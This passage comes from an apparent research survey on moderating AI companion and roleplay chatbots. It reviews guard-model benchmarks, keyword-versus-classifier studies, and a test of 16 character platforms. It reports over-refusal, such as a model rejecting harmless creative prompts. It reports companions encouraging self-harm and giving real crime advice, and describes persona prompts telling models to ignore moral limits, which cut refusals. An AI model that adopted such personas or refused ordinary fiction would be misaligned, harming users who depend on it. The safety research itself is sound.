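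The policy is part of the input text, along with the message. The layers mix information from the policy's tokens into the vectors for the message, so the same message can receive a different verdict under a different policy. The model has to learn to use the policy, so in some training examples Inan and colleagues removed the category that the text violated from the prompt and changed the correct answer to "safe". To get these examples right, the model had to check which categories were in the prompt.

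Llama Guard performs better when its prompt explains more about the categories. On a dataset that OpenAI had labelled under its own categories, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 with descriptions and two to four examples for each category. These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds, and 1 is perfect. The gains were small, but they were enough for Llama Guard to overtake OpenAI's own moderation service, which was built for those categories and scored 0.856.

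Applying several policies at once is harder. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model labelled a text correctly under every supplied policy in 46.3 percent of cases, compared with 43.2 percent for GPT-5 with reasoning. The test is strict because a single wrong label counts as a failure. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are also slow and expensive to run. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used up to 16 percent of all computation, even though the company uses small classifiers to select which content needs it.

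Not every guard model accepts new rules. *EduZone* (2026), a study of chatbot safety in schools, replaced the categories of Llama Guard 3 with educational ones and wrote new policies for ShieldGemma, a Google model, but could test Qwen3Guard only with its built-in categories. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a model that keeps fixed categories but lets the operator adjust their criteria in plain language. Built-in rules can be a poor fit for companions. Qwen3Guard's violence category includes depictions of violence, and its sexual category includes any sexual description of a person, so its rules would be much stricter than those of an operator that allows adult fiction.

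### Topic, sentiment and intent

In the sentence "By Friday I won't be a burden to anyone, and I feel wonderful about it," the topic is the user's dependence on other people and the sentiment is positive. The user could intend to die by Friday or to move out of a parent's house. A classifier trained to find the topic of suicide might miss the sentence, and a sentiment classifier would group it with good news. The grieving user's message is the reverse case, since its topic is suicide and its sentiment is sad, but the user intends to remember a sister.

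Operators therefore need to know what a score measures. OpenAI's moderation service has separate categories for self-harm in general, intent to self-harm, and instructions for self-harm. An operator could allow the general topic and respond only to the other two. The classifier still has to infer intent from words, which may not be enough. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, note that user intent is often hard to discern and can change over time.

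A high self-harm score also doesn't measure danger. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) tested moderation services on posts about suicide that ranged in severity up to attempts. The services' scores overlapped heavily between severity levels. They identified attempts fairly well, with an F1 of 0.712, but reached only 0.175 on suicidal thoughts, largely because they labelled too many posts as attempts. The best service had a macro-F1 of 0.395, against 0.562 for the best language model with clinical instructions. Both the model and the instructions differed, so the clinical wording may explain only part of the gap. All the posts were about suicide, so the test doesn't measure false alarms in ordinary conversation.

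### Word lists and classifiers on the same messages

No published study appears to run a word list and a semantic classifier on the same companion chats. The closest comparison uses messages from patients to their clinicians. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built for an American telehealth company to find messages about suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence or self-injury. The system used a broad list of crisis terms, chosen by experts, to select messages, then scored each one with a logistic regression. This simple statistical model applies the sigmoid function to a weighted sum of features and has none of the layers described above.

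The team trained the model on 721 messages and tested the system on 102,471 messages from October 2022, of which about 0.5 percent involved real crises.

| | Word list alone | Word list, then model |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 9,795 | About 820 (calculated from the other figures) |
| Precision | 5.7% | 66% |
| Recall | 99.3% | 97.5% |

The model removed more than 90 percent of the flags and lost very few real crises. According to the paper's error analysis, the list missed four crises, which contained phrases such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". But the paper's table of messages shows 28 crises that the list did not select, which would put the list's recall at 95 percent.

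The results support using a classifier after a keyword list, but they can't show whether a classifier alone would do better, because the model never scored the 92,676 messages without a listed term. The results also depend on which harmless messages the test includes. In an earlier test on 481 messages, drawn largely from the week before a crisis, the system caught 99 percent of crises but also flagged 88 percent of the other messages. A companion user who talks about a low mood every evening would probably send many messages that are similarly hard to classify.

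Other studies offer partial comparisons. The Twitch audit by Shukla and colleagues compared language models with AutoMod, which is not a plain word list. *EGS* combines a list of about 20,000 terms with a classifier and reports F1 scores for the combination. On 1,000 examples from the developers' own dataset, *EGS* scored 0.852 and Qwen3Guard 0.736. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, *EGS* scored 0.904 and Qwen3Guard 0.951. The developers attribute the lower score on XSTest to their stricter standards for schoolchildren.

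### Labels, surface cues and languages

A classifier repeats the judgements in its training labels, including the mistakes. Many labels now come from other language models. Ovalle and colleagues had a group of models label 60,361 records, then compared a sample of the labels with the majority view of three people. The two matched for 88 percent of requests and 83 percent of responses. Some of the mismatches are surely matters of opinion, but the classifier learns one answer for each.

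A classifier's judgments also depend on which examples it is trained on. Llama Guard's dataset had only 89 prompts and 96 responses about suicide and self-harm. Its prompts were the opening messages of conversations with an AI assistant, with no character or shared history behind them. The Qwen team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made the model label some borderline texts as safe that it had previously labelled unsafe. They therefore trained models on different proportions and labelled texts "controversial" where the models disagreed.

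Classifiers can also rely on surface cues, which gives them some of the same problems as word lists. If most training examples with "kill" are threats, the model can learn to treat the word as evidence of a threat. The Qwen team tried to prevent this by pairing unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as requests to make a bomb and to make a cake. A companion operator could similarly pair real threats with jokes between partners.

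*SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested whether language models rely on suicide-related words. It gave more than 40 models suicide-related messages from Chinese group chats, first intact and then with those words hidden. Many models' recall fell when the words were hidden, and only a few, such as DeepSeek-R1, maintained theirs. Removing the rest of the conversation hurt performance even more. Some of the loss from hiding words is expected, since the words carry real information and a person would also find the task harder without them.

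Test data can also contain surface cues. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) compared BERT with simpler models that use basic text features. On explicit Reddit posts, BERT's F1 was 98.6 percent and the simpler models reached about 91 percent. On a dataset of implicit suicidal texts, the simpler models exceeded 99 percent, while BERT reached 93.9 percent. Basic features are unlikely to capture hidden suicidal meaning that well, so the implicit texts may share some superficial pattern that made them easy to recognise.

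Classifiers can perform much worse outside English. In the Qwen team's tests on harmful prompts, the guard model WildGuard's F1 fell from 93.9 percent in English to 17.3 percent in Arabic. The largest Qwen3Guard model, in strict mode, fell less, from 92.1 percent in English to 88.4 percent in Arabic and 75.3 percent in Indonesian. Llama Guard's fine-tuning data was all in English, and Reflection intends its model only for English. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but with general knowledge questions, so the results don't show how well it classifies content in those languages.

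### Scores that are poor probabilities and verdicts without reasons

A classifier's score can be read as a probability only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the messages it scores at 0.7 break a rule. Swaminathan and colleagues found that their model overestimated the risk for scores between 0.1 and 0.5. One likely reason is that 31 percent of its training messages were crises, far more than in real use. The team set the threshold at 0.01, which suggests that 0.5 is not a natural dividing line. An operator should choose thresholds using a labelled sample of its own chats and check them again after any change to the model.

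Ovalle and colleagues calculated scores for models that write out their reasoning, using the probabilities the models assigned to their verdicts. Most scores were close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold to meet a limit on false alarms discards many real violations. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost matched Reflection's model on F1 for requests, but with false alarms limited to 5 percent, it caught 46.6 percent of the harmful requests, while Reflection's model caught 78.6 percent.

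Classifier decisions are also harder to explain to users than a match with a word list, since an encoder's score results from millions of multiplications. Some guard models give written reasons for their verdicts. *RealGuard* (2026) distinguishes models that write their reasons before the verdict from those that write them afterwards, when the reasons can no longer have influenced it. The RealGuard model reasons in vectors that people can't read, and a separate component turns them into a short explanation on request.

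Reasons a classifier writes before its verdict are not fully reliable either. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content, including statements that don't match the policy it received. A moderator handling an appeal should therefore compare the message with the policy itself. Rescoring the message without a particular word or earlier turn can also show whether the verdict depended on it.

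## Telling harmless roleplay from harm

A semantic classifier can use the rest of a sentence to interpret the word "kill", but in roleplay the whole sentence may belong to a story. Suppose a companion plays an apothecary and the user writes, "How much of this would stop a man's heart?" In a story of court intrigue, the user may be playing a poisoner, and the apothecary can sell him the poison. If the user has spent the evening describing a hated stepfather, the question may be a threat. If the user has said that he is tired of living, he may be asking about himself. Another user may have no interest in the story and want the lethal dose of a real drug.

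Each case needs a different reply, and a check that receives only this message can't determine which one. Two readings can also be true at once, because a user can say something through a character that would be hard to say directly.

People also need context to judge whether a request is harmful. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) paired risky requests with two contexts each, one that made the request safe to answer and one that made it unsafe. According to *Useless but Safe?* (2026), which reuses the data, there were 450 requests, and 21 people judged each pairing. Context significantly changed their judgments, except on requests involving crimes against children, which they judged unsafe in either context. Language models' responses did not always match people's judgments, particularly when commercial models received a request in a safe context.

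### Cues that separate fiction from harm

It helps to know who is speaking, and to whom. "I'll cut your throat" may come from a pirate the user is playing or from a user who is angry with the companion. Third-person narration and lines for several characters suggest fiction. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for such signs in 155 transcripts donated by Character.AI and Replika users. They set aside 41 that consisted only of storytelling, because lines in a story need not reflect the user's real state. Of the remaining conversations, 10.5 percent contained observable harm from the relationship. The researchers sorted the transcripts by hand and could see each one in full. A live service has to decide mid-conversation, and users can step in and out of character within a single message.

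Where a comment appears matters too. JanitorAI bans comments such as "I stabbed them" from reviews, even when "them" is a fictional character. It also forbids telling another user to kill themselves, whatever the tone or intent, even if the person claims to be joking.

One cue that roleplay is harmful is that it contains information someone could use to cause harm outside the story. A correct lethal dose is just as dangerous when a fictional apothecary states it, while an invented potion is harmless. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's rulebook for its own models, bars detailed, actionable steps for serious harm regardless of context, but allows gore and erotica in some artistic settings. This cue is valuable because the operator can apply it without guessing whether the user is sincere.

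Models tend to block too much under a rule that treats text as unsafe only if it supplies usable steps. When *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested this rule, some models still blocked requests that merely mentioned a harmful procedure. For companions, the rule is better applied to the companion's replies than to the user's messages, since any usable steps would normally appear in the replies.

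Consent separates a frightening scene that the user chose from one that the companion forced on them. An objection is the clearest evidence that the user does not consent, but "stop" may be a captive's line in a kidnapping story. A service can reduce the confusion by giving users a button or an agreed marker for speaking out of character. Many users want this kind of control. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of posts by Character.AI users, found that in 23 percent of posts users expected the chatbot to follow the conversation's context, and in about 11 percent they wanted to manage its boundaries on content or privacy.

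Consent does not make every scene acceptable, and age is the firmest limit. OpenAI says its models should refuse a request for a story about a high-school freshman having sex with a teacher, even as fiction. If someone writes "I'm fifteen" in a sexual scene, the scene therefore has to stop whether the user or the character is fifteen. In other scenes, it matters which of them is underage. OpenAI applies extra safeguards on romantic roleplay and self-harm to users who give an age under 18 when they sign up. Parents in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) made a comparison with film ratings, saying that a child too young for a film should not chat with its characters.

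Signs of real distress should override the fiction. They include details from the user's own life, such as a date or a pet that needs a new home, and a sudden change from the character's voice to the user's. The clearest sign is a statement that the danger is real, but a safeguard can miss even that. The news site Futurism tested a Character.AI chatbot that opened by placing the user on the edge of a bridge, about to step off. A crisis pop-up appeared once but did not return, even after the testers insisted that they were talking about real harm.

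*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) points out that validating what a user says can be supportive in an ordinary situation and harmful in a high-risk one. A companion therefore needs to notice danger as well as respond warmly. The user's mood isn't a reliable sign of danger either, and Chai chose to classify intent rather than sentiment.

### Twenty models as judges of Replika chats

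In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) measured how well language models make these distinctions. They collected screenshots posted to a Replika forum on Reddit between January 2021 and January 2026. Text-recognition software turned the images into 43,851 snippets of conversation from 7,074 users.

Three models screened every snippet. Three more then screened the 8,666 that at least two of the first three had flagged as unsafe. The researchers took the 1,595 snippets that four of the six models had flagged and added 700 that at least five had flagged. After they removed unusable text, 2,123 conversations remained, averaging seven messages each.

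One trained annotator gave each conversation one of nine labels. Eight were types of harm from *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), an earlier study of Replika: sexual behaviour, antisocial behaviour, physical aggression, verbal aggression, substance abuse, self-harm and suicide, control, and manipulation. The ninth was "no harm", which the annotator gave to 465 conversations. Twenty models, including the six from the screening, served as LLM judges and labelled the same conversations.

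Accuracy, the share of conversations that a model put in the right category, ranged from 26 percent for Llama 3 8B to 85 or 86 percent for GPT-4o (the paper gives both figures). GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 83 percent. Sexual behaviour made up about 48 percent of the dataset, so giving every conversation that label would have been far more accurate than using Llama 3 8B.

A judge can also be highly accurate and still raise many false alarms. Because 78 percent of the conversations were harmful, a judge that flagged every conversation would be 78 percent accurate despite being wrong about every harmless one. The false positive rates are more informative.

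| Model | Share of the 465 harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26% |
| Llama 3 70B | 50% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 69% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 90% |

Mistral Medium 3 flagged 417 of the 465 harmless conversations. It used the "no harm" label so rarely that its precision on that label was 100 percent. Qwen3-4B flagged very few harmless conversations but was only 53 percent accurate overall, so nearly all its errors must have been on harmful ones. It mislabelled about 59 percent of the harmful conversations, either as harmless or as the wrong type of harm.

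Ren and colleagues conclude that reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. It cut Qwen3-30B's false alarm rate from 69 to 12 percent, but the rates of the two DeepSeek models rose slightly.

Manipulation was the hardest category. All 20 models had precision below 80 percent on it, and the best, Qwen3-8B, reached 75 percent. Seventeen models fell below 80 percent on self-harm and suicide, two on substance abuse, and one on sexual behaviour. Manipulation often contains no telltale words, and its rarity in the dataset also lowers precision.

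### The abduction scene

One conversation that the annotator marked harmless is a short horror story. Replika's character looks around in panic for a way out or a way to help. The user writes that a man is dragging them away and that their screams fall silent. Replika then describes the kidnappers attacking one another over the loss of their "sacrifice" while its character slips towards the exit. Some models labelled this physical aggression.

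By the cues above, the scene is harmless. Both sides are narrating, the user writes their own abduction, and nothing in the scene would help a real kidnapper. But the prompt given to the judges defines physical aggression as any case in which the chatbot "simulates" physical force that can cause injury. Replika did simulate a fight, so a judge that followed the definition word for word could reasonably flag it. The definition of sexual behaviour is also broad, since it includes sexual conversations that the user enjoys. Some of the errors in the study may therefore come from the written policy rather than the models.

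A clearer policy could exempt violence between characters in a scene that the user has willingly joined. There is some evidence that this would help. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky and found that detailed rules produced less over-flagging than category names alone. However, in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that, although the models could learn from new information, they were unlikely to change a verdict when the context or the definition of safety departed from what they already treated as safe. An operator should therefore test a new exception on real scenes before relying on it. Operators could also use guardrails designed for AI companions, the subject of *CompanionSafe* (2026).

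### Weaknesses of the benchmark

The largest weakness is how Ren and colleagues chose the conversations. They included harmless chats only if several models had wrongly flagged them as harmful, so ordinary talk about dinner or work is mostly absent. Harmful chats that the screening models missed are also absent, which probably makes the judges look better at finding harm than they are.

The published rates don't quite fit this selection. If at least four of the six screening models had flagged each harmless conversation, the six models' false positive rates would average at least 67 percent, but they average 45 percent. The prompt asked separately for a safe-or-unsafe verdict and a category, and a mismatch between the two answers could explain some of the gap.

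The labels are also less independent of the models than they should be. The annotator's first labels agreed only moderately with the models' most common answer (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The annotator then reviewed the labels against the models' answers before finalizing them. This may have corrected mistakes, but it also brought the labels closer to the answers of the models that the study was grading.

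A second and third annotator would have shown how much of the disagreement was a matter of opinion. In *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026), three people judged whether 60 AI outputs helped someone manipulate or exploit another person. Their agreement was 0.49 on a similar scale. *PluriHarms*, a set of 150 prompts with 15,000 human ratings, includes borderline cases because people often disagree about them. When reasonable people disagree about a scene, whether a model's flag counts as a false positive depends partly on who labeled it.

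Ren and colleagues count a conversation as unsafe if the companion starts a harmful topic, or follows or escalates one the user started. If a user asks for something forbidden and the companion declines, the conversation can count as safe, so the results don't measure how well a model recognises users' bypass attempts.

### What the rates would mean for a million messages

Suppose a service handles a million messages, of which 10,000 (1 percent) break its rules and 990,000 are harmless. A check with 90 percent recall catches 9,000 of the violations. The table applies four false positive rates from the benchmark.

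| False positive rate | False flags | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 29,700 | 38,700 | 23% |
| 9% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 89,100 | 98,100 | 9% |
| 25% (GPT-4o) | 247,500 | 256,500 | 3.5% |
| 90% (Mistral Medium 3) | 891,000 | 900,000 | 1% |

Even at a false positive rate of 9 percent, false flags outnumber correct ones by about ten to one. At 90 percent, a flag is uninformative, because flagged messages break the rules 1 percent of the time, the same as messages overall. The rate would have to fall to about 0.9 percent for half of the flags to be correct.

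The 90 percent recall is an assumption that real models may not match. The false positive rates may not carry over either, because they describe whole snippets rather than single messages and come from conversations that had already confused several models. The same judges would probably raise far fewer false alarms on everyday small talk.

*PGuard* (2026) reports that several versions of its guard model blocked an average of 3.7 to 5.1 percent of real, harmless text queries and 2.3 to 2.8 percent of responses. At those rates, a filter would wrongly flag roughly 23,000 to 50,000 of the million messages, still well above the 9,000 correct flags.

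Companion chat may be harder to filter than ordinary traffic. For *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 102 adults talk for a week with characters modelled on popular ones from Character.AI. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 17 percent of the 17,305 message pairs, mostly for violence or harassment. Two of the researchers checked the flagged pairs, so the 17 percent isn't a false positive rate. But their examples include a user cheerfully beheading an enemy in a fantasy fight, classed as violence, and a chat about rich people as "fat cats", classed as harassment. An operator that allows adult fiction would probably count both as false alarms.

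### How strict should the checks be?

Users of Character.AI have complained about strict filters. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, studied 2,468 character descriptions and 2,078 Reddit posts. Violent or abusive relationships appeared in 22 percent of the most popular descriptions and 12 percent of a random sample, so dark fiction is a large part of the site's appeal. Users described filters that cut off a reply halfway or interrupted a scene at its climax. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common than complaints about too much.

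Such posts show only that the filters annoyed people. The filters may still have been justified, as many of the users were probably minors at the time. But Kieserman and colleagues also warn that heavy restriction may send users to less regulated services, where the original operator's safeguards no longer protect them.

False alarms also affect writers who have no interest in sex or violence. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tested AI tools for designing interactive stories. In its tests, an OpenAI image model refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content", even when they were retried.

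A strict filter may not flag the people most at risk more often than others. In the two-week study by Deng and colleagues, the moderation tool flagged 24 percent of message pairs from the group with the least depression, loneliness and anxiety, compared with 6 to 11 percent in the three more vulnerable groups. Users with more flags did not necessarily fare worse during the study. The groups were small, and the study excluded people with serious mental health conditions, but the result is a good reason not to treat a user's number of flags as a measure of danger.

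The argument for strict checks is that lenient ones miss too much harm. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, cites documented cases of Character.AI companions encouraging self-harm and having sexual conversations with minors. Giskard, an AI testing company, reports that commercial moderation services from OpenAI and others had low false positive rates but detected only 10 to 50 percent of unsafe conversations. Specialised guard models caught more but also raised more false alarms. Missing a suicide plan, which can lead to a death, is also much worse than interrupting a harmless story.

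An operator can ease much of this dispute by setting a different level of strictness for each kind of content. Checks for sexual content about children or working instructions for a weapon can be strict, because fiction loses very little when these are blocked. Violence between adult characters can pass unless someone objects. The operator can accept many more false alarms when checking for possible distress, because a flag may only add a crisis line number below the scene.

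Roleplayed violence towards partners remains hard to classify. The position paper *Responsible AI for AI companions must actively combat violence toward intimate partners* argues that users can rehearse abuse on a companion that never resists, and that the eventual victim may be someone who has never used the app. Such a user may be an adult who chose the scene, shows no distress and asks for no instructions, so none of the usual cues would mark the scene as harmful. The paper draws on research into domestic abuse and coercive control, and calls for monitoring that can detect patterns over many conversations. But some of the popular Character.AI characters that Kieserman and colleagues describe hit or capture the user, who plays the victim, so not all dark fiction on the platform is a rehearsal for abuse. A rule against all violence between partners would block both kinds of roleplay.

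## How character settings change the risk and how services screen them

A violent boyfriend character on Character.AI is usually violent before the user types anything, because another user wrote him that way. The user's own messages may be ordinary. In the study by Deng and colleagues, a participant asked a companion modelled on Walter White, the drug maker in the television series *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather have died or gone to prison. The companion chose death, because prison meant being forgotten and powerless. The researchers classed the exchange as self-harm content, although any viewer might ask that question and the answer suits the character. The participant belonged to the group with high depression, loneliness and anxiety.

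### How a definition reaches every reply

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write the reply of a model that plays a character as

rₜ = f(p, hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

Here f is the language model, p is the text that assigns the character and stays the same in every round, hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far, and uₜ is the user's new message. Suppose p includes the line "He threatens to hurt himself whenever you mention your friends", and the user writes "I'm having lunch with Priya tomorrow". An input check that receives only uₜ screens a harmless message about lunch. The model may still reply with a threat, which then becomes part of the conversation history used to generate the next reply.

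A character can make a model safer or less safe. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of attack prompts from 53.2 to 70.9 percent. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect in *Beware of Your Po!* when they changed a character's profile to include instructions to ignore moral and legal limits. Refusals of harmful questions by LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, fell from 91.4 to 63.3 percent. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) cites earlier work in which hostile personas made models much more toxic, while positive ones gave only limited protection.

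Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested seven models with eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. At first, the characters answered more harmful questions than the same models did without a character, and also refused more harmless ones. Over dialogues of more than 100 rounds, they gradually refused more harmful questions, until they refused nearly as many as the models without a character. Their style and knowledge of their backstory also faded.

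This suggests that a short test can catch much of a character's influence. However, the dialogues consisted of interview questions and everyday tasks such as recipes. A character's cruelty might last much longer if the user keeps playing along.

### What a word check on the definition misses

Character.AI requires creators to give a character a name and a greeting, while the tagline, description and definition are optional. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that the platform uses a basic keyword check to reject slurs and profanity in these fields. They still found a character described as a "pedophile", and it remained on the platform several months after they reported it. Any sensible blocklist would contain that word, so the failure lies in how the platform applied its check.

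Implied facts are a harder problem, because there may be no suitable word to list. Here are three invented lines from character definitions.

| Text in the definition | What a reader infers |
|---|---|
| "She started ninth grade last week and hates her locker." | She is about 14. |
| "He collects what people owe the family. Nobody pays late twice." | He works for a criminal group. |
| "Your mother married his father in the spring." | He is the user's stepbrother. |

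A ninth-grader is harmless as a character in a school comedy, but an operator must reject her as a romantic partner. Adding "grade" to a keyword filter would also flag teachers whose descriptions mention the grade they teach. A name alone can also produce a violent character. If a creator types only "Freddy Krueger", the model will play the murderer from the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, because it probably learned about him in training.

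A form that asks for the character's age would help, but creators can enter a false age. Parents and experts in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* worried about characters that misrepresent their age. According to Kieserman and colleagues, many creators also put several characters into one chatbot, such as a family or a classroom. A single age field would not cover them all.

A language model can draw many of these inferences. Wei and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, infer each character's age, occupation, personality and relationship to the user from its name, tags, description and opening scene. They checked 100 characters by hand and agreed with the labels in 96 percent of cases. An operator could probably do better, since it also has the full definition, which most platforms hide from the public. But Character.AI has about 18 million characters, and an error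 rate of 4 percent would leave about 720,000 of them mislabelled.

### The study of 16 character platforms

Wei and colleagues needed these labels for the largest safety test of character platforms so far. They chose 16 popular platforms, ranging from Character.AI, with over 100 million monthly visits, to Botify AI, with about half a million. On each, they selected the 100 most popular characters (or came as close as the site allowed) and 100 others at random.

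The questions came from SALAD-Bench, a public collection that covers 16 kinds of harm, including fraud, privacy violations and adult content. The researchers used the 5,000 questions that its makers had reworded to be harder to refuse. Each character received 50 of them, so a platform's popular characters together answered the full set, as did its random ones. The researchers asked each question twice in a row in a new chat, because some characters open with a fixed speech whatever the user writes. They then joined the two answers.

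A guard model called MD-Judge rated each answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe. The platforms averaged 65.1 percent unsafe answers, ranging from just under 39 percent for LoveScape to 80 percent for Joyland. Ten general models with no assigned character averaged 17.7 percent, and none reached 25 percent.

The gap was widest on questions about unfair representation of social groups and false beliefs, where the general models gave almost no unsafe answers and the typical platform answered unsafely about 60 percent of the time. Some characters also introduced a kind of harm that the question had not raised. Toxic replies to questions about something else made up 7.7 percent of the platforms' unsafe answers, compared with 3.2 percent for the general models.

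Some platforms permit adult content, so the researchers did not count it against characters that were allowed to produce it. Characters labelled as suitable for everyone, which were not allowed to produce it, still gave unsafe answers to an average of 46 percent of the adult-content questions.

Few of the safe answers were refusals. JanitorAI had the highest share, at 28 percent. But Wei and colleagues identified refusals mainly by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "As an AI". This method can miss refusals worded differently, so the true share is probably higher. In the study by Deng and colleagues, for example, a character turned down a sexual request with a joke about not doing the X-rated show for free, which contains none of the usual phrases.

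#### Which characters were less safe

The platforms run different models from the ones in the comparison, and many use looser rules and models fine-tuned for role-play, so it is unclear how much of the overall gap of 47 percentage points comes from the characters. Comparing characters on the same platform is more informative because they usually share a model. On all 16 platforms, the characters' scores differed by more than chance would explain.

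To combine the platforms, Wei and colleagues subtracted each platform's share of unsafe answers from the character's own.

| Character feature | Difference from the platform's average, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Villain, criminal, sex worker or adult content creator | More than +15 |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | About +13 |
| Enemy of the user | +8.2 |
| Lover or paramour | +7.2 |
| Dislikes the user | +5.0 |
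| Friend of the user | −4.2 |
| Acquaintance of the user | −4.7 |
| Child | −9.7 |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | About −10 |

Of the demographic features, occupation had the most widespread link to risk, while race had almost none. The scene's location also had little link to it. The features overlap (a villain, for example, is likely to be cruel and to dislike the user), so the table does not show what changing one of them alone would do.

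Villains can be expected to be rude, and Wei and colleagues accept that fiction with only pleasant characters would be dull. They are more concerned that criminal characters also gave real-world advice on fraud and other crimes, which the story doesn't need.

Popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 platforms. The difference was statistically significant on eight of them and was at most about 10 points. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures could make popular characters less appealing, which would give operators a commercial reason to relax safeguards on the characters that need them most.

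The low score for child characters means only that they gave fewer unsafe answers to SALAD-Bench questions. Operators have to keep child characters out of romances whatever the score.

#### Predicting safety from a character's features

Wei and colleagues then trained programs to use features such as these to pick out the less safe characters, without any test conversation. They called a character "unsafer" if its score was at least one standard deviation above the mean, and "safer" if it was below the mean. The best program reached an F1 of 0.81.

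That result is useful, but the task was easier than an operator's would be because the researchers left out every character between the two groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is about a third of all characters. The F1 also depends on the share of unsafe characters in the test. A program that flagged every character would score 0.67 if half were unsafe, but about 0.39 if the two groups were in the proportions a bell curve implies.

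Predictions for particular kinds of harm were weaker. The best F1 was 0.75 for security threats, 0.70 for toxic content and 0.59 for adult content. An operator could use the overall prediction to decide which characters to examine first, but it would be a poor reason to ban one.

Individual scores are also noisy. With 50 questions, a character whose true rate is 65 percent could easily score anywhere from 52 to 78 percent. Some characters in the "unsafer" group were probably there by chance.

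#### How far to trust the figures

The automatic judge, MD-Judge, made mistakes that largely cancel out in the platform average. On 500 answers that the researchers labelled themselves, it had a precision of 85.3 percent and a recall of 88.4 percent. It therefore overcounted unsafe answers by about 4 percent (0.884 / 0.853 = 1.04), and correcting for this would lower the average from 65.1 percent to about 63 percent. A larger problem is that MD-Judge rated each question and answer without the character's story, so it may have treated some harmless fiction as harmful.

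Testing a character with single questions in new chats misses most of what happens in a relationship, such as whether the character grows more controlling over a month or raises a harmful subject with someone who chats about work. Few users open a chat with a question from a safety benchmark, either.

The comparison is also dated. The general models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, and the platforms may have changed their models too. The links between character and safety will probably last longer than the exact percentages, but someone would have to repeat the test to know.

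The choice of characters can also change a platform's result. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* tested only two Character.AI characters, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend", and avoided ones such as "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully" because they could inflate the harm rate. That is reasonable for a comparison with Replika, but it would be a bad way to estimate what Character.AI users encounter, since many of them choose "Alice the Bully".

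### What role-play training does to a model

An operator can also build a character into the model itself by fine-tuning it on examples of how the character talks. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct separately for each of 95 characters. The resulting models were better at role-play, but their average refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 98.5 to 74.8 percent.

The researchers then studied ten characters more closely, using three models and three sets of harmful questions. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's parameters, with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. The table gives average refusal rates in percent, with and without their remedy, SaRFT.

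| Model | Before | LoRA | LoRA with SaRFT | Full | Full with SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 95.06 | 83.32 | 93.55 | 72.97 | 87.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.31 | 82.96 | 92.93 | 81.31 | 91.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.10 | 85.69 | 96.98 | 91.44 | 95.15 |

Every model lost some safety. Lighter training was not always gentler, as Gemma lost more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

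Refusal rates differed widely between characters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model for Freddy Krueger refused 23.5 percent of harmful inputs, while the one for Queen Catherine, a wise and careful ruler, refused 94 percent. This agrees with the platform study's finding on villains, and here every character had the same starting model.

SaRFT tries to find the training examples that do the damage. It gives the original model two different prompts, one with the character's profile and one with the same profile plus instructions to ignore moral and legal limits. For a question x and its scripted reply y, it calculates

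s_role = log [π_role(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

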